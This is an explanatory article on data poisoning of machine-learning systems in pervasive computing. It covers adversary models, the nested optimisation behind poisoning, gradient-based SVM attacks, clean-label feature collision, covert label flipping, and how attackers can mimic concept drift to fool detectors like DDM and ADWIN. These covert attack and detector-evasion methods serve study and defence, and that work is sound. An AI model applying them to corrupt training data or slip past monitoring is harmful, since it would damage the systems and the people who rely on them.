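# Data poisoning of machine learning in pervasive computing, and defences for changing environments

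## How pervasive systems come to learn from data they do not control

Pervasive computing, or ubiquitous computing, is computing built into everyday devices and places, which senses its surroundings and adapts to them. Phones, smartwatches, thermostats and networks of roadside sensors are all examples. Much of the adapting relies on machine learning: a program works out its rules from examples, and nobody writes the rules by hand. Those examples are the training data. In pervasive systems they are often third-party data, that is, data from people, devices or datasets that the system's operator does not control. Data poisoning exploits this. An attacker changes or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. (Older papers use the name "causative attack".)

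A phone app might recognise when its user is walking and keep learning using data from many users' phones. It uses a classifier, a function that sorts motion readings into a fixed set of categories, here "walking" and "standing". Each training example pairs a series of readings with a label, the category they supposedly belong to. Training uses these examples to set a decision boundary, the line that separates possible readings the app classifies as walking from those it classifies as standing.

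A simple example with invented figures shows how false data move the boundary. An app reduces every few seconds of motion to one number, the strength of the swing, and puts the boundary halfway between the averages for standing and walking. With 100 standing examples that average 1 and 100 walking examples that average 5, the boundary is 3. An attacker then contributes 25 walking examples, also averaging 5, labelled "standing", without touching the app's code or anyone else's phone. The standing average rises to (100 × 1 + 25 × 5) / 125 = 1.8, and the boundary to 3.4. The app now mistakes anyone walking with a swing between 3 and 3.4 for someone standing still.

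How soon such an example takes effect depends on the style of training. In batch learning the operator collects a body of data and fits the model to all of it at once, perhaps repeating the exercise every few weeks. In online learning the model changes a little with each new example, by a rule such as

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; x, y),

where w stands for the model's parameters, x for the readings, y for the label, ℓ for the model's error on that example and η for the size of the step. Many devices sit somewhere in between. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, a survey of about 70 works on learning in microcontroller-class devices, describe a buffer with one condition for admitting an example and another for triggering an update. A buffer that holds a single example gives online learning.

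### How far devices already learn in the field

Keyboards are the clearest large-scale example. A keyboard's language model predicts the next word from the preceding ones, so ordinary typing provides training examples that nobody has to label. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The earlier system used federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. For one Japanese model, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. In the newer system, phones upload encrypted training examples, which only a published program on sealed-off server hardware can decrypt. It gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. The staff who run the training cannot read the uploads,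 which protects the people typing but also means that any check for false data has to be automated. Daly and colleagues note that Apple has used federated learning for Siri and its own keyboard.

On smaller hardware, most of the real applications that Pavan and colleagues found adapt only once, at installation, for example to a wake word that the owner has chosen. Sensor calibration is the only one in which the device keeps adapting to changing conditions. A walking app that learns continuously from a crowd is therefore closer to what phones do today than to what a typical microcontroller does, and even the phone keyboards learn in large batches.

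### One turn of the loop

The walking app needs a first model before any user installs it, and its developer may well build one from an open dataset. The familiar ones are small. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) mentions datasets with 30, 51 and ten volunteers. The makers of the 30-volunteer set, UCI HAR, filmed the sessions so that they could label the data by hand. Such care takes time and money, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) observes that developers who lack either sometimes take data from the internet or from outside suppliers. Anyone who can alter a dataset before the developer downloads it has the earliest opportunity to poison the model.

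Once the app is running, the phone's accelerometer and gyroscope record its movements. Malicious software on the phone can skew those readings before the app receives them. *Securing Pervasive Systems Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lagesse, Burkard and Perez, 2016) describes this kind of attack on health apps. An attacker can also manipulate the sensor's surroundings instead of using software. Strapping a phone to a machine that rocks at walking pace makes it record walking, and placing a heater next to a thermostat makes it record a warm room. The paper omits this physical route, which should be included because the device stays intact and an inspection of its software would find nothing wrong.

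The app then cuts the readings into short windows. The wearable system in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses windows of 100 consecutive samples. The app reduces each window to features, which are numbers that summarise it, such as the strength and rhythm of the movement. Malware that can reach the raw readings can therefore distort the features too.

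Labels are hard to collect outside the laboratory. Researchers can film volunteers to record what they are doing, but a user at home can at best press a button. Pavan and colleagues found that some designers ask the user for a few examples, while others take the answer from a second sensor, script an enrolment session or choose methods that need no labels. If the walking app relies on its users to say what they were doing, an attacker can reach it through other users' devices. In crowdsensing, where an operator collects measurements from many people's devices, an attacker can pose as an ordinary contributor, go for a walk and submit the readings as "standing". Shahid and colleagues based their attack on this method. Mithsara and colleagues point out that some activities, such as walking and jogging or sitting and standing, produce such similar motion that a swapped label is hard to notice.

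Training comes next, either on the operator's server or on the devices themselves. When devices exchange model updates, the operator does not see the readings used to produce them, and one device's false labels can still affect the models on the others. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that false labels at some nodes of a vehicle network spread over several hops and corrupted learning elsewhere. Flipping every label at the 70 most accurate nodes reduced average accuracy to 0.53, roughly what guessing would give. This is close to a worst case, since a real attacker may not know which nodes are the most accurate.

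Finally, the app acts, for example by counting steps or signalling to a smart home that someone is up and moving around. People respond, the sensors record their response as new data, and the loop starts again. Some systems label part of the new data with their own predictions, so an early error can become a training example.

Lagesse and colleagues give an example of what a corrupted loop could do in a home. A smart home is meant to preheat the oven as its owner arrives from work, but an attacker causes it to turn the oven on as the owner leaves. They did not test this imagined case or explain how the false data would get in. Malware on the owner's phone could add a false record of a remote "oven on" command each morning just after the front door closes. After enough mornings, the system would learn to turn the oven on when the owner leaves.

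### Poisoning, evasion, noise and faults

A wrong answer from such a system can also come from evasion, the other well-known attack on classifiers, which alters an input to fool a model that is already trained. Cinà and colleagues give the example of printed stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. The stickers move one input across the decision boundary without changing the boundary. Poisoning changes the boundary itself. In their example, a company floods a rival's customer with spam containing the rival's name, until the customer's spam filter treats the name as a sign of spam and discards the rival's genuine messages. The changed boundary continues to affect messages that the attacker never touched. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy, lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack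 on predictive AI.

The distinction between evasion and poisoning is somewhat blurred when a system trains on its own inputs. Someone who shakes a phone to collect step-count rewards is committing evasion. If the app later trains on those readings with the label "walking", the shaking has also poisoned it, whether or not the person intended it.

A user who presses "standing" a few seconds after setting off mislabels a window of walking. Across thousands of users, such accidental errors fall in many directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way, as in the toy example above. The amount of false data also matters. An experiment by Shahid and colleagues is an odd test of amount and aim, because it picked both the training examples to mislabel and their wrong labels at random. It used the UCI HAR data, which covers six activities. A random forest,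 which pools the votes of many decision trees, classified 92% of the test data correctly when trained on clean labels, 84% when 5% of the labels were wrong, 56% when 15% were wrong, and 27% when 30% were wrong. A small neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, 39% and 19% at the same error rates.

Those falls are surprisingly steep. When 30% of labels are flipped evenly across five wrong categories, about 70 of every 100 walking windows keep the right label and about six carry each wrong one. A learner that follows the majority label among similar examples should therefore lose little performance. The figures also come from a single round of batch training on an open dataset, not from a live system. They are some evidence that false labels from contributors can ruin a walking classifier, but a weak guide to how many false labels that takes.

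The remaining case is ordinary faults. A pressure sensor's readings drift with age, temperature changes and mechanical stress, and Pavan and colleagues treat this as a normal reason for a device to keep recalibrating. Data from other people can also do harm without anyone intending it. In *PULSE*, Campana, Salami and colleagues (2026) designed wearables that learn from their own wearer and from devices they happen to pass. They warn that a passing device's update may be useless or damaging simply because its owner moves differently or wears the sensor on a different part of the body. The wearables therefore accept an update only when it points in broadly the same direction as their own data, which would be a sensible precaution even without an attacker.

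### Why learning in the field raises the exposure

When a model is trained once on checked data, an attacker can only influence it before training ends, and the operator has time to inspect the data. The activity labels in UCI HAR, for example, could be checked against video of the participants. Nothing users do after release changes the model's decision boundary. A model that learns in the field can be influenced for as long as it keeps learning, and an attacker can send some data, watch how the model behaves, and then send more.

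The operator also has less information for judging the data. As Pavan and colleagues note, the model that will run on the device does not yet exist when designers evaluate the system, so testing before release cannot show whether that model is reliable. Labels are also scarce. A device that learns a new spoken command from a handful of recordings gives each one a lot of weight, including any false one. Unfamiliar data may also reflect a real change in the environment, known as concept drift, and the system needs those data to adapt. An operator who rejected everything unfamiliar would therefore block adaptation as well as manipulation.

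A frozen model, however, can become outdated. Privacy rules once limited the models in SwiftKey, another phone keyboard, to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that they modelled recent data poorly as a result. SwiftKey's developers have since trained on newer typing data, with added privacy protection. Pavan and colleagues sensibly argue that if the data do not change after release, learning on the device has no advantage over collecting more labelled data and retraining offline, so there is no reason to accept the extra exposure.

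A system's exposure also depends on whose data it learns from and how soon it trains on that data. A wearable that learns only from its own wearer excludes other contributors, but it remains open to malware and tampering. Campana and colleagues also doubt that one device will always gather enough labelled data to learn well. Batch retraining gives the operator, or the operator's software, time to examine the data before training, while online learning leaves hardly any.

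### The proposal of 2016

Lagesse and colleagues, at the University of Washington Bothell, described an early version of this problem for pervasive computing. They argued that systems which train in the field are the most vulnerable because nobody has verified the data. The reasoning is plausible, but they did not measure how much more vulnerable such systems are. They proposed a defence that sends data sources test queries, requests whose correct answers the system already knows or can check, often enough that frequent attacks are not worthwhile for the attacker. They also outlined a modular testing framework that would let researchers swap attacks, defences, learning algorithms and applications. The paper presents both as "ongoing work". It includes formulas for how often an attacker should attack and how often the system should query, and a diagram of each component, but no experiments.

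## What a covert and strategic attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that the walking app withstands poisoning means little without a description of the attacker. Twenty-five false examples that someone made up casually are much easier to withstand than 25 that someone calculated using the app's own training data. An adversary model states what is assumed about the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and timing.

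These four parts draw on earlier work on spam filters and network monitors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) sorted attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, or poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which only probe or deceive a finished model. Security violation describes the harm. An integrity attack gets harmful items accepted as harmless, an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information. Specificity ranges from seeking errors on one chosen item to seeking any error at all. For poisoning, security violation and specificity together describe the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues discussed knowledge, capability and repeated retraining separately from these axes.

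They also described the contest as a game. The defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, decides how to corrupt the data. A strategic attacker takes the defender's choice into account and may give up if the attack is no longer worthwhile. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

### Goal

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy keeps the three violations for predictive AI but defines integrity more broadly, as making the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. This definition suits the walking app better, because neither "walking" nor "standing" is a harmful item that a filter should block. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) knew of no poisoning attack aimed at privacy, so only the other two violations are relevant here. NIST divides poisoning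 into four classes.

| Class of poisoning | What the attacker wants | What the attacker must control | Example in the walking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Errors on inputs of every kind | Part of the training data | The app confuses walking with standing for everyone |
| Targeted | Errors on a few chosen inputs | Part of the training data | The app records one patient's daily walk as standing |
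| Backdoor | Errors on any input containing a hidden pattern, the trigger | Part of the training data and some later inputs | Two taps on the phone make the app record standing as walking |
| Model poisoning | Any of these effects | The model's parameters, or the updates that devices send in federated learning | A phone sends the server a doctored update |

Real attacks can be hard to classify. NIST describes detectors that monitor an industrial plant's sensors for signs of attack. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent readings because the plant's normal signals drift. During retraining, an attacker can supply readings that imitate those of corrupted sensors, so the detector later misses the real attack. NIST lists this under availability, but by its own definition it looks more like an integrity violation, because the detector misses exactly what the attacker wants it to miss.

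An attacker may also want to cause errors for one group of people, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning. The toy attack that moved the app's boundary from 3 to 3.4 is an example, because it affects only people who walk with a gentle swing, perhaps because they are old or ill. According to NIST, the attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of false examples required is proportional to the size of the group. If the group is small, the app's overall accuracy hardly changes.

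### Knowledge

Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They argued that designers should assume the attacker knows the algorithm, as cryptographers do with their ciphers. Designers can more reasonably hope to keep the data private, because many systems already protect users' data for other reasons.

Both NIST and Cinà and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system. Attackers rarely know this much, but assuming they do shows how a defence performs in the worst case. In NIST's terms, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its ordinary interface reveals, and a gray-box attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Sources do not use these terms consistently. For example, attackers often train a substitute model on similar data, prepare false examples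 against it and send them to the real system. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box attack, whereas NIST discusses it under gray-box settings.

This method makes secrecy a weak defence for the walking app. Anyone can download an open activity dataset such as UCI HAR, compute the usual features and train a substitute model. Cinà and colleagues report that attacks prepared on a substitute often succeed against the real model under mild conditions, though some depend on details that the substitute may not reproduce.

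What attackers know also affects which goals they can pursue. Huang and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the words in a user's email. An attacker who knew only the user's language could send messages containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail in general. An attacker who could guess half the words of one expected email could try to block that email specifically.

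### Capability and timing

NIST lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code. The other two are the ability to query the model and "label limit", which is a restriction meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels. For an app that learns from a crowd, an adversary model should state whether the attacker can change labels, features or both, what share of the data they control, and how many devices they have.

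Huang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of limit on how an attacker can change the data. In their insertion model, the attacker adds only a few examples but can make them as strange as they like. A contributor who uploads invented sessions to the walking app is one such attacker. In their alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the examples, but only slightly, for instance with malware that adds a little to every accelerometer reading or a heater near a thermostat.

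Their study of a network monitor shows how much damage small alterations can do. The monitor took readings from 54 network links, learned the main patterns in normal traffic and flagged anything that did not fit. During training, an attacker added junk traffic along one route so that large swings there came to look normal, and later flooded the same route. The attacker could see traffic only at the point where the junk entered the network, but junk that raised average traffic on the links by 10% increased the share of floods the monitor missed from 3.67% to 28%. The monitor learned without labels, so checking for false labels could not have exposed the attack. A network of temperature or pressure sensors that learned "normal" in the same way could have a similar weakness, although the experiment did not test one.

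What an attacker can change also depends on who supplies the labels. Huang and colleagues thought it implausible that people running SpamBayes on their own mail would deliberately mislabel it, so an outside attacker would have to trick them into doing so. They warned that many webmail users, by contrast, might themselves be malicious. The same is true of people using a crowdsensing app.

In the toy app, 25 false examples have the same effect on the averages whether they come from one phone or 25. But the number of devices matters if the operator limits how much any one phone can contribute, and colluding devices can also appear to confirm one another's readings.

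An attacker may act once, for example by altering an open dataset before the developer downloads it, or over many rounds of retraining. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the network attack that added slightly more junk each week, which took longer but was harder to notice.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

Once a designer has settled these assumptions, finding the most damaging attack becomes a mathematical problem. In slightly simplified notation, Cinà and colleagues write it as

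max over δ ∈ Δ of E(V; w′), where w′ = arg min over w of L(D ∪ P(δ); w).

The second half describes the defender's training. D is the clean training data, P is the set of examples the attacker controls, δ is the changes the attacker makes to them, and P(δ) is the changed set. The defender trains on D and P(δ) combined (∪). L is the training error of a model with parameters w, and "arg min" gives the parameters that make L smallest, which are the poisoned model's parameters, w′.

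The first half describes the attacker's choice. V is a set of correctly labelled examples that the defender does not train on, and E is the model's error on them. Δ is the set of changes the attacker is able and willing to make. The attacker looks for the change in Δ that makes E largest after the defender trains in the normal way.

In the walking app, w consists of two numbers, the average swing for standing and the average for walking. The average of a group of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them, so taking these averages minimises L, the total squared distance of the examples from the average for their label. E can be the share of windows in V that the app misclassifies.

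The same structure covers other goals. To cause errors on chosen inputs, the attacker defines a set T of those inputs, paired with the answers the attacker wants, and minimises E(V; w′) + E(T; w′). The first term keeps the model accurate elsewhere, so that its owner notices nothing, and the second makes it give the wrong answers on T. For a backdoor, the inputs in T contain the trigger. The attacker's knowledge determines how much of D and L the attacker can use in the calculation and how much must be replaced with a substitute. Timing fits the formula least well, because the formula describes a single round of training.

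The problem is hard to solve exactly. Each change to a false example alters the trained model, so in principle the attacker must retrain it to find out whether the change helped. Even choosing the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### The attack on support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) found a practical approximation for one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Only those examples and the ones on the edge of the gap influence the boundary.

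The attacker starts by copying an example from one category, say an image of a handwritten 7, and labelling it "1". After training an SVM with this image included, the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels would increase the error on V fastest. The attacker then moves the image one step in that direction:

x ← x + tu,

where x is the list of pixel values, u is the direction and t is the size of the step. The label stays the same. The attacker updates the SVM, calculates a new direction and repeats the process until the error more or less stops rising. Online learning adjusts the model to reduce its error on the data, and this attack adjusts a piece of data to increase the model's error.

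The calculation works because a slight shift in a training example moves the SVM's boundary smoothly, as long as the same examples continue to determine the boundary, so the steps have to be small. The method is not guaranteed to find the most damaging image, because it stops at the first peak in the error that it reaches. It also gets stuck if the image moves to where it no longer influences the boundary.

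Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained SVMs on 100 images at a time to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the reported example runs, altering a single mislabelled image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the mislabelled image before it was altered, so the false label alone does not explain the increase. During the attack, the lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, so the more damaging image also matched its false label better.

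One image in about a hundred is a very small share, but the result needs some caution because the training set was tiny and the results varied a lot when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random samples. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called "generally, an unrealistic assumption", and could set the label.

The attack calculates the features that would do the most damage, but producing them can be hard, especially with sensors. For digits, the features are simply the pixels, but an attacker on the walking app would need a movement that produces the calculated strength and rhythm, and there may be no human movement that does. Malware that can write readings or features directly avoids this problem. Biggio and colleagues left open the general problem of finding real inputs that produce the calculated features.

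Mithsara and colleagues call the experiment the first poisoning attack, but NIST dates the first known one to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. The experiment's lasting contribution was to turn the nested problem into a procedure that others could adapt. Solving that problem for large neural networks took a lot of computation, and Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it was still unclear whether attacks meant to cause general damage could seriously harm such networks in practice.

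### False labels and correct labels

The SVM attack changes both the label and the features of its false example. Label flipping changes only the label, as when a contributor submits real walking data as "standing". It needs no calculation or access to the model. NIST notes that causing general damage this way may take a large share of false examples, but that a few can be enough to cause errors on chosen inputs.

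Label flipping is impossible if the attacker cannot influence the labels. For example, a walking app might get its labels from a second sensor or a supervised session, and malware researchers often get theirs from antivirus programs. In such cases, the attacker can still attempt a clean-label attack, which changes the features so slightly that the label remains correct.

One such method, feature collision, targets models that reuse part of an existing neural network to compute their features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular input z. They take a correctly labelled example x from another category and look for a small change δ that minimises

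‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²,

where φ is the part of the network that computes the features and the bars measure distance. To a person, the changed example still looks like x and deserves its label. In the features the model uses, however, it lies next to z, so training on it pulls z into the wrong category. Cinà and colleagues report that the method becomes unreliable if the attacker does not know φ exactly, or if the defender retrains the whole network and φ changes.

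Keeping the labels correct hides an attack from anyone who checks them, but makes it harder to carry out. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. Cinà and colleagues reviewed clean-label attacks meant to cause general damage to neural networks, and these altered a high proportion of the training set. The reviewers doubt that many real attackers could control so much of the data, especially when it is crowdsourced. That seems right for an outside contributor, but less so for someone who can alter an open dataset before release.

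### What staying covert costs

A covert attacker makes only changes that they expect the operator not to notice. In the nested problem, this means choosing a smaller set Δ. Cinà and colleagues give a simple version, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which limits the size of the change to at most a small number ε. The attacker may also have to limit the number of false examples and the loss of overall accuracy. NIST points out that attacks meant to cause general damage are usually easy to detect from a model's ordinary performance figures, so a covert attacker has reason to choose narrower goals.

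The toy walking app, with its 100 honest standing examples averaging 1, shows the cost. If an attacker adds m examples with swing x, all labelled "standing", the boundary moves up by

m(x − 1) / 2(100 + m).

Adding 25 examples of someone shaking the phone hard, at a swing of 13, moves the boundary from 3 to 4.2. Using ordinary walking instead, at a swing of 5, moves it to 3.4, as before. If the operator discards any standing example with a swing above 2, the attacker can stay within this limit by standing still and fidgeting until the phone records 2. These examples are correctly labelled, and 25 of them move the boundary only to 3.1. That is a quarter of the shift caused by the mislabelled walking examples and a twelfth of the shift caused by the shaking examples.

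The attacker can try to make up for this by adding more examples, but that soon becomes conspicuous. Moving the boundary to 3.4 by fidgeting takes 400 examples, four times the number of honest standing examples. No number of fidgeting examples can move it past 3.5, because the standing average cannot exceed 2. For this simple learner, then, a limit on each example also limits the total damage.

Other learners give much weaker protection. Clean-label attacks on deep networks work because a change too small for a person to see can move an example a long way in the features the network uses. A limit on changes to the raw readings may therefore do little to reduce the damage, and the operator would also need to check the features. Such a limit also does not stop an attacker from swapping the labels of similar activities, since that leaves the readings unchanged.

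A 2025 experiment by Mithsara and colleagues tested how easy such swaps are to spot. They took readings from a phone in the wearer's front pocket, gave them the label of a similar activity and asked general-purpose language models whether the label was wrong. Without any examples to guide it, ChatGPT-3.5 missed three of 14 kinds of swap: climbing stairs labelled as going down them, walking labelled as climbing stairs, and walking labelled as going down stairs. Gemini missed one and ChatGPT-4 none. All the samples had false labels, so a model that marked every label as wrong would have scored perfectly. The researchers also measured how often the models restored the right label, how quickly they answered and how much text they produced, but none of these measures shows how much accuracy an activity classifier would lose by training on the swapped labels.

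## Telling an attack from a real change in the environment

A covert attacker can also make poisoned data look like a real change in honest data. Suppose many users of the walking app start carrying their phones in handbags, which damp the movement, so that a walk records a swing of about 2.5. With its boundary at 3, the app misclassifies these walks as standing, and it should learn from the users' corrections. Now suppose that users carry their phones as before, but attackers fidget until their phones record 2.5 and label the result "walking". The app receives the same numbers and labels, so it wrongly makes the same adjustment.

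### Kinds of drift

Let p_t(x, y) be the probability that an example arriving at time t has readings x and correct label y. Concept drift has occurred between times t and u if p_t(x, y) and p_u(x, y) differ. Because

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y | x),

the change can be in either factor. The first, p_t(x), describes how common each reading is. The second, p_t(y | x), describes which label is right for a given reading. If cold weather makes people walk more briskly, strong swings become more common but still mean walking, so only the inputs have changed. Researchers call this virtual drift. The handbags cause real drift, because 2.5 used to mean standing and now often means walking.

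An attacker can imitate both kinds of change. False labels look like a change in the right answers. Correctly labelled fidgeting only makes some inputs more common, but in the previous section's example it still moved the toy app's boundary from 3 to 3.1. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) adds that a change in inputs alone can trigger needless retraining.

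Drift also differs in speed. In sudden drift, the stream switches from an old distribution D₀ to a new one D₁ at a single moment. In incremental drift, it moves from one to the other between times t₁ and t₂. Korycki and Krawczyk describe example j during that period as

p_j = (1 − α_j) D₀ + α_j D₁, where α_j = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

If the drift runs from example 1,000 to example 2,000, α is 0.25 at example 1,250, so that example has a 25% chance of coming from the new distribution.

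In gradual drift, the stream alternates between the old and new distributions, and the new one appears more and more often. Korycki and Krawczyk give this a separate formula, in which example j comes from D₁ if a random number between 0 and 1 is no greater than α_j. If a new number is drawn uniformly for each example, this probability is again α_j, so the two formulas describe the same thing for each example, although the verbal definitions differ. When people's walks weaken over several months, their swings pass through 4.8 and 4.5 on the way from 5 to 4, but a mixture of the old and new distributions contains only swings typical of one or the other.

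The mixing formula also describes poisoning. An attacker who supplies a share α of the stream and slowly raises it causes incremental drift towards a distribution they have chosen. In an attack, α can rise only to the largest share the attacker can supply, whereas in a real change it can reach 1.

### How a drift detector works

A drift detector monitors a stream and signals when the model needs to adapt. In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which tracks how often the model is wrong. After i examples, it calculates the error rate p_i and its standard deviation,

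s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i).

If the environment is stable, the error rate should fall or level off as the model learns. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. It then replaces the model with one trained only on the examples that arrived since the warning.

Suppose the walking app has misclassified 40 of its first 400 examples, its best record so far. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is 0.015, which puts the warning level at 0.13 and the drift level at 0.145. If the app now gets every second example wrong, the warning comes after about 16 more examples and the drift signal after about 32. The new model is first trained on the roughly 16 examples between the two signals. An attacker who can trigger the alarm may therefore have supplied much of the new model's training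 data, while the 400 older examples are no longer used.

Detecting a real change can greatly reduce a model's error. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on an artificial stream in which the correct label for every input reversed partway through. A neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. They also predicted price movements in an Australian electricity market. On the final day, a decision tree trained on all the earlier data was wrong 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the recent data that DDM selected.

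DDM needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and a walking app rarely gets one. If users supply the labels, false labels also raise the measured error rate even when the model is right.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent values, such as a model's errors or a sensor's readings. If the window can be split so that the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN drops old data and the window shrinks. Otherwise the window grows. The operator therefore does not have to guess in advance how fast the environment will change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. ADWIN can still miss a change that leaves the average the same, such as a switch from a steady value of 3 to an even mix of 1 and 5.

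Both methods can detect a change without identifying its cause. Poisoning may also not trigger them. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoned data streams from IoT networks, the alarms of a DDM variant almost never coincided with poisoned examples.

### Why the stream alone cannot settle the question

The central difficulty is a short argument:

1. The detector receives only the stream.
2. An attacker can produce a stream that a real change could also have produced.
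3. So no rule applied to the stream alone can separate the two.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. A rule takes a stream and returns either "attack" or "real change". Let A be the probability distribution of streams under the attack, and B the distribution under the real change. If A and B are the same, the rule returns "attack" equally often in both cases. A rule that catches 90% of these attacks also rejects 90% of the real changes they imitate. If the imitation is imperfect, then

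(share of attacks caught) − (share of real changes rejected) ≤ TV(A, B),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to any set of streams. More sophisticated learning cannot get around this limit. The reversed labels in Gama and colleagues' test stream are a good illustration, since an attacker who flipped every label in a stable stream would produce exactly the same data.

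When an attack and a real change would produce the same data stream, an operator can still decide whether to let the model adapt. If attacks cause one in 20 such changes in the stream, the chance of an attack is still one in 20 after the operator has seen the data. At that risk, adapting may be sensible for a step counter but reckless for a medical alarm.

The first premise is often false, because an operator may know which device sent each example, hold some trusted data, have provenance records, or be able to send a source a test query. This information helps only if the attacker does not control it too. For example, a location record adds little if the malware that altered the accelerometer readings can also alter the location. Privacy protection can make the premise true if it removes the link between an example and the phone that sent it.

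The second premise is most convincing when one attacker controls the whole stream. If a wearable learns only from its wearer, malware on it could replay a recording of somebody else's walk, and the data would match those of a wearer whose walk had really changed. The attacker has to know what a plausible change looks like, which open activity datasets help with, and has to keep the false data coming for as long as a real change would last.

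Imitating a real change also limits the attacker, because the system learns only what such a change could have taught it. Hardly any change in a household's habits would justify turning the oven on whenever the owner leaves. A fixed safety rule could therefore block the smart-home attack that Lagesse and colleagues imagined, without anyone having to work out whether the data were false.

### When the attacker controls only some sources

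The second premise is much weaker when the attacker controls only part of the stream. Imagine ten roadside thermometers that all read 15°C. A warm front raises every reading to 20°C. An attacker who controls one thermometer can also raise the average to 20°C by making it report 65°C, but the other nine readings and the median stay at 15°C. The attack is therefore easy to distinguish from the warm front using all ten readings, but impossible to distinguish using only the average.

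Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, worked out how large a change such an attacker can hide or fake. In their model, reading i comes from the distribution

(1 − ε_i)F_i + ε_i H_i.

F_i is the distribution of honest readings, H_i is anything the attacker likes, and ε_i is the attacker's share, which never exceeds some limit ε below one half. The attacker can choose a different H_i for every reading. Let κ be the size of the smallest real change in the average, σ the upper limit on the honest readings' standard deviation, n the number of readings and L the shortest stretch between changes. Li and Yu proved that no method can reliably find the changes if κ/σ is below roughly

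√max(ε, log(n)/L).

Above roughly that level, their own method can find them. "Roughly" covers constant factors that the formula leaves out.

The term log(n)/L reflects ordinary sampling noise. With 10,000 readings and at least 1,000 between changes, it is about 0.009, so an attacker who controls much less than 1% of the readings barely makes the task harder. For larger shares, the limit is about σ√ε, which is 0.2σ for a share of 4% and 0.5σ for 25%. To see where the square root comes from, suppose a real change moves a share ε of the readings by σ/√ε. The average then moves by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and the standard deviation stays close to σ. An attacker who controls the same share can produce the same readings without any real change.

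Li and Yu look for larger changes by comparing neighbouring windows, much as ADWIN does, but they replace the plain average with one that extreme values cannot shift far. They tested a version of this on daily measurements of fine-particle pollution in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. An existing method designed to resist outliers found two changes in the original data. After Li and Yu added false values to create an apparent change on 17 January 2020, the existing method found only the false change. Their version found the same two changes with and without the false values.

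The guarantee has conditions that a sensor network may not meet. It covers independent readings of a single quantity, such as temperature, and the basic method needs to know ε. The version used on the Beijing data estimates ε but lacks the same proof. The limit on ε also offers little protection if one person can register any number of fake phones.

Some real changes affect only a few sources, so an attacker could imitate them even under a firm limit. For example, a dozen new users with an unusual gait would change a small part of the walking app's data, and an attacker with a dozen phones could do the same. The second premise therefore still holds for local changes, though it fails for changes that should reach every honest source. A local change is enough for an attacker who wants to harm one small group.

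### Single false examples and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk studied adversarial drift, an apparent change in a stream that an attacker has produced by poisoning. They distinguished two forms.

In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual examples with false labels or altered features. These examples form no pattern of their own. Korycki and Krawczyk expect them to interfere with adaptation during a real change, but not to cause a false drift alarm. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent group, like the fidgeting that attackers labelled "walking". A filter for isolated outliers would miss them because they resemble one another. The attacker needs to know more about the real data than in an instance-based attack.

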